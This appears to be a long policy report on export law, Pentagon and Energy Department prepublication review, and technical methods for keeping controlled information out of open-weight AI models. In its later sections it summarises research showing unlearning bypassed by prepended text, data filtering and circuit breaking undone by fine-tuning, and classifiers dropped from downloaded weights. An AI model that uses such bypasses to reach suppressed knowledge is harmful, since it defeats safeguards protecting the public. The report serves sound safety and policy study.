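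The bureau had also told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled items. Its passage suggests that many legislators thought the bureau lacked this power, although a court would have to decide that from the existing law.

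The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights, through distillation. This means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. But distillation takes a lot of work and produces an imperfect copy, so it is a weak reason to treat a single conversation as a transfer of the whole model.

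#### What changes when users can download the weights

The government would not need this theory for an open-weight model, because the user receives the weights themselves. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export control, and the Harvard essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. A download is therefore much easier to treat as an export than a chatbot's answer is.

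Section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR, and the publication exclusion puts published technology outside the EAR. If Anthropic had posted Fable's weights on a public website in May, the June letter would have had no obvious basis in that section. The letter would also have achieved very little, because the company could have stopped distributing the weights but could not have recalled copies others had already downloaded.

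The essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the publication exclusion to defend the closed version of Fable too. This seems doubtful if the controlled technology was the model itself, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable but none could download and share it. The exclusion fits an open-weight model far better.

A letter sent before publication would be harder to resist. The exclusion does not cover unpublished weights, so the department could require a licence to send them abroad, and then argue that uploading them to a public site was an unlicensed export. The developer would answer that the same upload published the weights and ended the department's authority. The regulation defines technology as published, roughly, when someone has made it public, and does not address the moment of release. Few companies would want to defy a direct government order to test that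 argument.

Such a letter would also affect a company's staff, because engineers who work with weights receive the technology directly. Graylin and Rosenwasser warn that a ban on foreign nationals would deny most engineers at American laboratories access to their own models, citing figures that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. Those figures overstate the effect, because naturalised citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under the deemed export rule. Even so, a ban could exclude some of the people best able to repair a faulty safeguard.

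American orders also give the government little control over models developed abroad. The day after Anthropic received its letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this release as a response to the order. Z.ai could not have trained the model in a day, so the order probably influenced the advertising more than the model. But customers who had just lost access to Fable had a new reason to download GLM-5.2.

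The Commerce Department could control open weights by publishing a new entry on its control list. Mayer Brown suggests that the department might use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items the list does not yet cover, once it has settled which technical features make a model dangerous. The department would also have to amend the publication exclusion to cover weights already on a public website, as it did for gun files, and free speech law may limit how far it can go.

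The government could not easily use sanctions law instead. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the President broad power over foreign transactions, but the Harvard essay notes that Congress barred using that power to restrict "informational materials". A published file of weights might well qualify, since it consists entirely of information and anyone can copy it. The government could argue that weights don't qualify because people use them to run a machine rather than read them. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

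## How do governments and their contractors review AI material before publishing it?

US federal agencies must publish much of the AI code they write and keep restricted information out of it. Both requirements appear in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for federal agencies on the President's behalf.

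### What agencies have to share

Agencies must share their custom-developed AI code, including models and their weights, with the rest of the government if the application is in active use. This applies whether their own staff or a contractor wrote the code. They must also publish AI code as open-source software "where practicable".

Four exceptions limit both duties. An agency may withhold code if a law or regulation restricts sharing it. The memo's examples include patent law, classification law, the ITAR and the "Export Asset Regulations", apparently a slip for the Export Administration Regulations. An agency may also withhold code if sharing it would create an identifiable risk to national security, the confidentiality of government information, privacy, or the public's rights or safety. It may do the same if a contract forbids release, or if release would create an identifiable risk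 to the agency's mission, operations, systems or staff.

The memo does not make clear whether agencies must publish model weights. It counts weights as code when discussing sharing within the government, but the next sentence lists "AI code, models, and data" as separate things. The publication requirement mentions only AI code, so an agency that published its training scripts but withheld the weights could reasonably argue that it had complied.

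In a separate paragraph on leaks, the office says agencies "should assess the risks associated with AI models", because a model may reveal sensitive details of its training data. In a footnote, it warns them not to assume that a model poses the same risks as the data behind it. This is sensible, since models don't retain most of their training data, but the office prescribes no test. It also uses "should" for this assessment and "must" for sharing. An agency that never checks a model for memorised text may have no identifiable risk to cite, and could conclude that nothing prevents release.

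Many of the most sensitive models fall outside the memo. It does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, such as a computer system for intelligence or military command. Its definition of an agency also excludes government-owned laboratories that contractors run for national defence research. The SHARE IT Act covers the sharing of custom source code. The Department of the Interior's *2025 Open-Source Software Policy* (2025) assigns responsibility for carrying out the Act in that department.

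### The Pentagon's review, step by step

Suppose an Air Force laboratory fine-tunes a small open-weight model on 5,000 unclassified engineering reports about cracks in a fighter aircraft's landing gear. Its engineers want to post the weights on Hugging Face so that civilian mechanics can use the model.

Governments and their contractors need clearance before publishing AI material. The Department of Defense's *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014), an instruction last amended in 2022, requires a review of all official information on military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to the department. This duty applies for life to current and former employees, service members and contractors who have had access to the department's information. It covers novels about military subjects but not books on unrelated subjects such as gardening.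 A company that has never worked with the government has no such obligation. The voluntary federal review of commercial models that the White House was discussing in August 2026 covers only closed models, according to Tech Brew.

The laboratory's own part of the department reviews the material first. It must confirm that the release contains no classified information or CUI and reveals nothing that would harm operational security. Operational security means protecting unclassified details, such as a delivery schedule, that could help an enemy predict what a force will do. The reviewers must also consider whether a reader could learn something sensitive by combining the release with data that is already public. For many subjects this internal clearance is enough.

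Technical data often needs review outside the laboratory. If it may be militarily critical and nobody has decided who may see it, the laboratory must send it to the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review (DOPSR). The Defense Department's definition of "militarily critical" includes significant improvements to weapons and equipment, so reports on how to strengthen a fighter jet's landing gear could well qualify.

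A government official must sign the request form, even if a contractor built the model. The laboratory then sends three printed copies of the material in its final form, or e-mails one file if the material is shorter than 100 pages. The laboratory must submit a technical paper at least 15 working days before it needs an answer, and a book at least 30.

DOPSR's reviewers look for classified information, CUI, export-controlled information and operational security problems, and check that the text does not conflict with government policy. They may send it to other offices or agencies with an interest in the subject. They can clear it, clear it with optional corrections, clear it if the author makes certain changes, or refuse. The laboratory has 60 days to appeal in writing against a refusal or a required change, and the department's director of administration and management makes the final decision.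 The laboratory is still responsible for releasing any material that DOPSR clears.

### Where the procedure fails on weights

The department designed this procedure for material that people can read. Its examples are books, theses, conference papers, speeches and technical data, but the list is open-ended and does not exempt models. Taken literally, the procedure would require the laboratory to print three copies of its model's weights for the reviewers, who would learn nothing from them. At 500 numbers to a page, each copy of a model with a billion weights would fill two million pages.

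The engineers could give reviewers something readable in place of the weights, such as a paper or sample answers. A paper would explain the model's purpose and design, but not which measurements it had memorised. Sample answers would show what the model produced for certain questions, but a longer or better-chosen prompt might bring out something else. Reviewers could ask for a technical test of what the model has memorised, but the department's instruction does not mention one.

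The 5,000 reports would be the most useful thing to review. If DOPSR cleared every one for public release, the model could not disclose a secret by quoting them. But this would take a great deal of work. By comparison, the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore together sent the office only 190 publications in a year.

Even then, the reports might reveal more together than separately. One might record how many landings a part survives before it cracks, another how many aircraft still have the older part, and a third when replacements will arrive. A model trained on all three could help someone estimate how many fighters will be out of service in a particular month. The Pentagon's rules cover this danger, because they require security review of unclassified information that could compromise secrets "individually or in aggregate". But 5,000 reports form about 12.5 million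 pairs, even before counting groups of three, which is too many for any office to check by reading.

If the reports are already public, anyone can combine them, and the model only makes the job quicker. The model matters more if the laboratory has never published the reports as a set. In that case, if the department clears them one at a time, it could release a combination that it would have refused if a reviewer had noticed it.

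A model is also harder to correct than a paper. When DOPSR objects to a sentence in a paper, it puts red brackets around the sentence and the author deletes it. A model has no separate set of weights for each sentence in its training data, so a reviewer cannot mark one for deletion in the same way. The laboratory could remove the report from the training data and retrain, but this would produce a different model. Authors normally have to resubmit cleared material only if they make substantive changes, and the department has not explained how that rule applies to retraining. The Law Reform Institute's staff argue in Just Security that export law has a similar problem because its rules assume discrete transfers.

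### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run some of the most sensitive, including Los Alamos and Livermore. Its order *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026), approved on 5 August 2026, requires research results to be made public as soon as practicable unless a restriction applies. Each contractor has at least one Releasing Official, who coordinates submissions to the Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). Under OSTI submission instructions that predate the order, this official must verify that all the necessary reviews are complete. The official therefore relies on classification and export control specialists to have done those reviews properly.

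The department keeps a "risk matrix" of sensitive science and technology. A laboratory that has finished research on a restricted topic must also notify the office that paid for the work and the office that oversees the laboratory before publishing. The order does not require their approval, though an office that learned of a planned release could presumably object.

The order lists the products it covers, including reports, articles, scientific data and software, but does not mention model weights. The list is not exhaustive, so a laboratory could probably treat weights as either software or data, and this choice may affect the review. For data, scientists must provide a plan for the funded research that describes how they will share the data and any security limits on sharing it. For software, every laboratory must announce its programs on DOE CODE, a public platform. According to OSTI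 (2024), laboratories can submit code directly or announce it for official review and release.

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), which explains how the department will follow M-25-21, makes OSTI responsible for preventing unintended disclosures in released data, in consultation with program offices and lawyers. Developers also consult the department's lawyers if a model needs training data with protective markings. The legal consultation depends on those markings, so a controlled drawing that an engineer forgot to mark could enter the training set without a lawyer knowing.

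In November 2025, the Department of Energy (2025) was still seeking advice on how to anonymise and "desensitize" data so that developers could train models on sensitive or proprietary material.

#### A dispute over who can approve a release

In February 2024 a hotline complaint accused the nuclear weapons laboratories of publishing research in violation of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025) examined four publications and did not substantiate the complaint. Los Alamos had found ITAR information in three of its papers and sent them to the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review (DOPSR), which approved them for release. Approval by DOPSR or the responsible agency exempts technical data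 from ITAR licensing. Several offices at Livermore had reviewed the fourth publication and found nothing that export rules restricted.

In these cases, DOPSR's approval legally allowed Los Alamos to publish information that its own reviewers had identified as controlled. A laboratory could try to use the same exemption for a model trained on ITAR data.

However, officials disagree about whether DOPSR is the right office to ask. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, told the inspectors that DOPSR had no authority to interpret the ITAR or decide whether a paper contained ITAR information. It had advised the laboratories to consult the State Department's trade controls office instead. The laboratories replied that they were entitled to use the exemption, and the agency said it could advise its contractors but not compel them to use a particular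 process. The inspectors recommended asking the State Department for a formal opinion, and managers promised to submit the request by the end of 2025.

The two laboratories also sent publications to DOPSR for review at very different rates. In 2024, Los Alamos sent 94 of its 12,263 journal publications, less than 1%. Livermore sent 96 of its 1,202 publications, about 8%, in the 2024 fiscal year. The inspectors did not explain the difference. The laboratories may count publications differently, work on different subjects, or disagree about what needs outside review.

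### Genesis-Science-1

The government is planning to release its own open-weight model. *Launching the Genesis Mission*, a White House executive order of November 2025, instructs the Energy Department to build a platform for training scientific AI models on federal data. The department must vet outside collaborators, draw up standard agreements for sharing data and models, and require compliance with classification and export control law.

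On 7 August 2026, two days after approving its new publication order, the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for science. The American company Arcee AI is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1. In *About Genesis-Science-1*, the department promises to publish the weights, a technical report and some of the "workbenches", simulated research projects for training the model.

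The main control applies to the training data. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* states that the department's material will enter the programme only after completing its release-review process. This is better than trying to inspect finished weights, because if every training document is fit for public release, no prompt or later fine-tuning can make the model recite a restricted one. It still depends on reviewers judging each document correctly, and it does not rule out sensitive combinations of approved material.

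Universities, companies and other laboratories can also contribute material. The Department of Energy says it reviews their applications in five stages: scientific fit, "rights and handling", the readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. The rights and handling stage seems the natural place to check for controlled information, but the department has not described what reviewers check there. Applicants submit only a description of their material, which sensibly prevents them from sending a sensitive file before anyone has considered it.

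The timetable leaves little time for a new review. Applications for the first round of basic training data closed on 14 August, and selected contributors had to deliver by 28 August, two weeks later. That is less than the Pentagon's minimum notice for a single technical paper. The schedule is reasonable for material that has already been cleared, but it could put pressure on contributors whose material has not.

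Arcee also wants material that laboratories don't usually publish, including logs, partial results and records of failure, to teach the model how research proceeds. The department's publication order excludes preliminary analyses and drafts from its definition of scientific and technical information, so reviewers who mostly handle finished papers may have little experience with them. For example, a paper might report one successful simulation, while the logs also contain the settings for 40 others that the researchers chose to leave out.

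Arcee will evaluate and release the finished model. It also promises in its announcement that people will approve decisions about security and publication, but the promise appears in a description of how the model will carry out research tasks, so it may not refer to releasing the weights. Neither Arcee nor the department has described a final check of the weights for controlled information.

### Technology control plans

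Contractors and universities that work with export-controlled material often write a technology control plan, which explains how a project will keep the material away from people who may not legally receive it. A typical plan lists the controlled items, the people who may use them, and the rooms and computers where they may do so. Staff usually sign it after a briefing. The plan mainly prevents deemed exports during the work, but it can also require approval before anyone publishes the results.

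Reviewers first have to work out what is controlled. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* describes an export review as finding out the "who, what, where and why" of an export. Staff screen the people involved, classify the item and get a licence if they need one. The lab, which the University of California manages for the Energy Department, also warns that research otherwise free of export controls can become subject to them if a sponsor dictates which results may be published. Software produced by research is controlled unless it is open source. A team's publication plans can therefore affect whether it needs a technology control plan.

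A plan written for documents may not cover a model trained on them. The company that makes missile motors, for example, might restrict its folder of drawings but not the weights of the model it fine-tuned on them. A machinist could then copy the weights to an ordinary laptop without realising that the plan should apply. A careful company would list the weights as controlled from the day training began until a reviewer cleared them.

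Contractors do not always protect sensitive material well, even when the rules are clear. *GAO Urges DOD To Boost Risk Management At Agency* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that the Pentagon agency overseeing contractors' protection of classified information documented more than 800 security violations and 1,000 open vulnerabilities in the previous fiscal year. These figures do not show how often information reached outsiders, and a violation may be as minor as an unlocked safe.

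### Mistakes in both directions

Reviewers rely heavily on markings, particularly for CUI, which is hard to recognise without them. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) checked a sample of documents for the required headers, footers and other labels. According to ClearanceJobs' *Inspector General Finds CUI Practices Lacking at DoD* (2023), the audit concluded that improper or inconsistent markings can increase the risk of unauthorised disclosure and can also restrict information unnecessarily. The department had not made clear to its staff that training on the subject was compulsory.

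The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026) raised further concerns about how parts of the department mark CUI. The concerns arose in 2025 while inspectors were investigating the use of outside messaging apps for official business.

Missing or unnecessary restriction labels could do more damage in a training set than in documents stored individually. A developer who builds a dataset from thousands of files will probably use a program to exclude those labelled restricted. The program will let through every controlled document that nobody labelled and discard harmless ones that someone labelled out of caution. A person reading a single file might notice either mistake.

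Reviews can also fail because of the people who carry them out. In *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022), the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General investigated a claim that someone at Los Alamos had signed a document as a classification reviewer without authority. It made four recommendations to ensure that only authorised people carry out these reviews.

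Excessive secrecy is harder to measure, because withholding a document causes no incident for inspectors to investigate. In one small example, the Energy Department once restricted its own list of declassified facts. Reviewers also have a reason to be cautious, since they may face an inquiry if they clear a secret by mistake but will usually hear only from the author if they hold back a harmless paper. A reviewer asked to approve a file of model weights, which nobody can read, may find it safest to refuse.

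Delay causes similar problems. The Department of Defense sets no maximum time for a prepublication review and advises authors not to sign a publishing contract until it ends. A wait of several months annoys a historian, but an AI model may be out of date by then. The Department of Energy has complained of a related delay, in which its own staff could not use many advanced AI services that were still awaiting the security authorisation meant to prevent leaks.

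## Can controlled information be removed, or its absence shown, before release?

Reviewers cannot find controlled information by reading a model's weights, so developers need technical methods to check for it. Some apply to the training documents, some to the training process and some to the finished model. Acting early tends to work better, because a model cannot reproduce a document that was not in its training data.

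### Screening the documents

Programs can sort documents by sensitivity fairly accurately if the documents resemble their training data. *DISC* (Bass, Albanese and Zampieri, 2024) collected 2,450 declassified American documents on Afghanistan, China and the Philippines, of which 1,487 had once been Secret or Top Secret, and trained five kinds of program to tell these from the rest. The programs scored between 0.94 and 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which is high only if a program finds most of the once-classified documents and raises few false alarms.

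These scores may overstate how well the programs work. The team does not describe deleting classification markings from the text, and Zainab and colleagues' program became clearly less accurate on leaked cables without their markings. The official labels are also not fully reliable. One program flagged a sentence about Taiwan's air defences that the archive listed as unclassified, and the researchers concluded that the program was probably right.

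Old documents must also be converted from scanned pages into text, which can introduce errors. Bass and colleagues used a language model to repair these errors, and they present one repaired passage, about arms deals with Iran in 1985, as free of errors. In the original, the United States evidently planned to sell replacement items to Israel, but the repaired version names Iran as the buyer.

Even a very good filter misses many documents in a large corpus. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on dangerous biology that used about 410 million web documents. In tests, its keyword list caught about 98% of the relevant documents. If one document in 10,000 in a corpus of this size were controlled, and a filter for controlled information worked equally well, the filter would miss about 820 of the 41,000 controlled documents.

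The keyword list also flagged 8.4% of the corpus, or about 34.5 million documents. If the hypothetical filter did the same, reviewers would read about 860 flagged documents for each controlled one they found. The developer could instead delete everything the filter flagged, but would lose a lot of harmless text. Neither choice would catch the 820 missed documents. Publishing the dataset would expose them all, though a large model trained on it might reproduce very few.

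A keyword list for secrets is also hard to get. A good list of search terms for a secret weapons programme would reveal a lot about the programme, so the agency running it may not want to give the list to a company.

To find export-controlled documents, a program has to compare their contents with the control lists. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a small test of whether Claude Opus 4.8 could find the right entry on the Commerce Department's list. The model recognised an Nvidia circuit board from a photograph and a chip-making machine from a name the researcher had mistyped. Sometimes it used hints in the question, such as an item description that gave exactly the measurements specified in one entry, but real documents rarely contain such hints.

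IAPS gives no accuracy rate. It argues that no errors are acceptable and that checking an answer takes an official as much effort as working it out, so a model saves labour only if it is at least as reliable as a human officer. That standard is sensible for granting licences, but a less reliable model could still be useful for checking a dataset of several hundred million documents, most of which nobody would otherwise check.

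Screening one document at a time also misses compilation. Bass and colleagues note that a document's classification is at least as high as that of its most sensitive paragraph, but may be higher. A corpus can likewise have a higher classification than any of its documents. They did not design their programs to find such combinations.

Most developers also remove duplicates from the dataset. Carlini and colleagues found that this makes a model less likely to memorise a passage, but one copy of the passage remains. Deduplication also misses a fact that several documents describe in different words.

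### Removing a whole subject

A developer who removes everything on a sensitive subject doesn't have to tell secret documents from public ones. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered versions. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on dangerous viruses and related subjects. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

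The team tested the models with questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The strictest filter reduced the score from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing, on a version of the test in which the model could not compare the possible answers. Average scores on general knowledge fell by only about half a percentage point.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, over about 10,000 steps. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one, according to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026), a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

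Filtering did not prevent the models from using information that a user supplied. Another model wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A safeguard added after training reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

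This weakness is serious for capability diffusion but hardly matters for an information leak, because someone who pastes a secret missile manual into a prompt already has the manual.

#### Later experiments

Other groups have confirmed that filtering works, to varying degrees. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that filtered harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

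The researchers also found that a filter's test score can mislead. They compared several programs on artificial documents, then used the best one as a second check on real training data. With this check added, the filter no longer reduced harmful knowledge at all. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine by removing individual tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data instead of whole documents. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model's performance on medicine with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

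Filtering looks weaker against someone who has the missing data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed virus proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost ability for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. The researchers estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

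That estimate is the cost of repeating the fine-tuning by O'Brien's team, which by his account did not restore everything. A full reversal may therefore cost more, but the computing would still be cheap. The documents might be expensive; O'Brien and colleagues note that the benchmark questions and the accompanying collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make.

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and he worried that his paper had painted a "too rosy" picture. He had argued in 2025 that a model that must be given the dangerous information offers little beyond a search engine. He changed his mind partly because newer models help him greatly with programming, even though he already knows how to program.

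Filtering training data protects better against leaks than against diffusion, because an attacker who wants to restore a secret measurement by fine-tuning must already know the measurement. This holds only if the filter caught every copy. If the model memorised a copy that got through, fine-tuning on other text might bring it out, as it has brought out memorised text from published novels.

Filtering is also less useful for secrets that a model can work out. A commenter on O'Brien's page suggested asking a model for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second, without using the word "bomb". A model that knows physics and chemistry well might answer even if its training data never mentioned bombs. In an account of GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering, Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any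 method to separate cleanly.

### Changing how the model trains

Some methods alter the training process itself. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting text from some of the removed documents. A model with about a billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

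That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of 18 novels. The method also works better for medical information than for secrets, because the developer has to keep the unwanted documents and use them throughout training. A company that found classified cables in its data could hardly do this lawfully.

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the finished model, so a developer does not need to know which documents are sensitive. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) describes the usual procedure. At each step, the training program calculates how each example would change the weights, reduces any change above a fixed limit to that limit, and adds random noise before updating the weights.

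The formal definition, which *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) also sets out, compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Let M be the training method and S any set of models it might produce. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero and ε is 3, adding a memo to the training data can multiply the chance that the model reproduces it by at most e^3, or about 20. A one-in-a-billion chance without the memo would rise to at most 20 in a billion. The guarantee still holds after release, however much a user fine-tunes the model, unless the user trains it on the memo itself.

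The guarantee weakens quickly if the same fact appears in several records. Removing one record can change the probability that the model reveals the fact by a factor of up to e^ε. If ten records contain the fact, removing them all can change the probability by a factor of up to e^(10ε), which is about ten trillion when ε is 3. With a limit that large, the model may still not reveal the fact, but the developer can no longer guarantee that it won't.

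Protection also depends on what counts as a record. If the developer counts each short passage as a separate record, a long manual that repeats a measurement in every chapter gets much less protection than a one-page memo.

The noise makes models less capable. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) reports that earlier attempts produced either poor models or meaningless guarantees, which researchers blamed on noise that had to grow with the number of weights. In the paper's experiments, private fine-tuning with carefully chosen settings achieved good results at ε values of 3 and 8. *VaultGemma* (2025) presented the then-largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its developers detected no memorisation but acknowledged that it was still less useful than models trained normally.

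A defence contractor might consider this method for a small model fine-tuned on repair reports. It would protect a detail that appeared in only one report, but the same protection would prevent technicians from getting that detail from the model. A tolerance that appeared in 200 reports would be easier for the model to learn and would have almost no formal protection.

### Unlearning

A developer who discovers a controlled document in the training data after training can remove it and train again, but this is expensive for a large model. Unlearning, a cheaper method, adjusts the trained model's weights to remove particular knowledge while leaving its other abilities intact.

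Some unlearning methods only make knowledge harder to reach. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods with questions about hazardous biology. One method, ELM, reduced the model's accuracy from 66.5% to around 30%, but adding irrelevant text before each question raised it to 57.3%. The other methods were much more resistant to such prompts, though four of them made the model worse at unrelated tasks.

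These tests used only prompts, and a person with the weights can do much more. RMU, another of the eight methods, withstood the prompts without much loss of general ability. But when Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a filtered model with about a billion weights, fine-tuning the model on 150,000 tokens was enough for it to match an unfiltered one.

Users can undo a safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own records could restore the suppressed knowledge without knowing it was there.

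Unlearning is therefore a poor way to prepare weights for publication. Developers also have to know what to remove, and secrecy rules may keep them from finding out.

### Testing the finished model

One test for memorisation must be set up before training, when the developer inserts marker strings, often called canaries, into the data. A marker might be a made-up sentence that ends in a random six-digit number. After training, the developer compares the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to the other 999,999 possibilities. If the planted number ranks first, the model has almost certainly memorised it. The developer can plant some markers once and others ten or a hundred times to learn how much repetition the model needs to memorise them.

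This measures how readily a model memorises text in general, but it cannot show whether a particular secret was in the data. A random number may also be harder to memorise than an ordinary sentence. An agency could get more direct evidence by putting a unique marker in its restricted documents. If a public model later produced the marker, the agency would know that the document, or something copied from it, had been in the training data.

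Extraction audits require a copy of each document the auditor is looking for, but expert questioning does not, because a specialist can recognise a dangerous answer wherever it came from. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how this questioning works for biological weapons. The experts ask short factual questions, hold long conversations about weapon design, and give the model tasks with several steps, such as designing a genetic sequence and writing a laboratory procedure for it. To test creativity safely, they may ask it to engineer a harmless organism. They also record how easily a user can get around the model's refusals.

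#### The nuclear tests

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has questioned Anthropic's models in this way since April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the company believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The agency's specialists could check the answers against real secrets. Anthropic did not disclose what they found, so the public does not know whether any model produced Restricted Data.

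After a year of testing, the two organisations began to develop their classifier for nuclear conversations. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that it could be shared outside the government. Anthropic turned the list into a program and tested it on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

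These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying. In a set of 300, about 219 would have been worrying and only 81 harmless, and the classifier missed 11 of the worrying ones. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 81 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Real users mostly ask about nuclear weapons for innocent reasons, and in actual use the classifier flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second program, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, recognised that these ones were about the news.

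The classifier might help a company that runs a closed model, but it is a separate program that reads conversations on the company's machines and does not change the model's weights. If Anthropic published both, anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the classifier. Maiwald and colleagues make the same point about safety classifiers for open-weight models generally.

A developer could try using such a classifier to screen training documents. It would need new tests, because a classifier that recognises a suspicious question may not recognise a page from an engineering manual. Chen's team found a similar gap between artificial and real documents.

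### How secrecy and export law hinder testing

The nuclear project depended on a government agency's cooperation. Even then, the NNSA could not share everything it knew, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. A university or small developer that wants to release a model usually has no such partner. Its staff could ask the model how to build a nuclear weapon, but they would not know whether the answer was accurate or secret.

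Export law delays testing when testers need a licence to share results with foreign colleagues. Bloomfield and colleagues report that getting a licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests within weeks. A company can wait for the licence, test with American staff only, or risk breaking the law.

The ITAR obstruct testing more than the EAR do. Under the EAR, companies need no licence to share many kinds of biological technology with citizens of the 43 members of the Australia Group, an association of countries that tries to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR require permission for almost every transfer of technical data to a foreigner, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover information about biological agents. Both departments can grant permission for several years at a time, which would help a company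 that regularly works with the same experts.

Americans may also worry about testing alone, because the EAR forbid them to provide any service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Someone who persuades a model to describe such a weapon in order to report the danger is not trying to build one. Bloomfield and colleagues think the ban should not apply to such a person, but they want the Commerce Department to say so explicitly.

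They also propose exempting approved organisations that employ experts from low-risk countries, keep records and accept audits. OpenAI asked the White House for something similar in October 2025. These changes would not cover nuclear secrets or classified documents. Export law does have one benefit here, since a company that could be liable for its model's output to foreigners has a good reason to check that output.

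### Why a clean test does not prove absence

A test that finds nothing may have used the wrong prompts. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on what a model might reveal, and that other attacks would probably extract more. Testers have limited time and money, whereas people who download the weights can keep trying for years, using methods invented after the tests. Nobody can test what a model's information would reveal when combined with facts that are not yet public.

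Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee, but only about individual records. For models trained without it, the best evidence that a model contains no controlled information is a complete record of training data that reviewers have cleared. A laboratory that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model will rarely have such a record, because the fine-tuned model also inherits whatever the original learned from the web.

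## How strong is the national security case for restricting open releases?

The national security case for restricting open releases rests on five claims: a release gives adversaries something valuable, they could not readily get it elsewhere, nobody can take it back, a review or restriction would keep it from reaching them, and the security gained would outweigh the restriction's drawbacks. One false claim can defeat the case. If an adversary already has a missile drawing, for example, keeping another copy off the internet protects very little.

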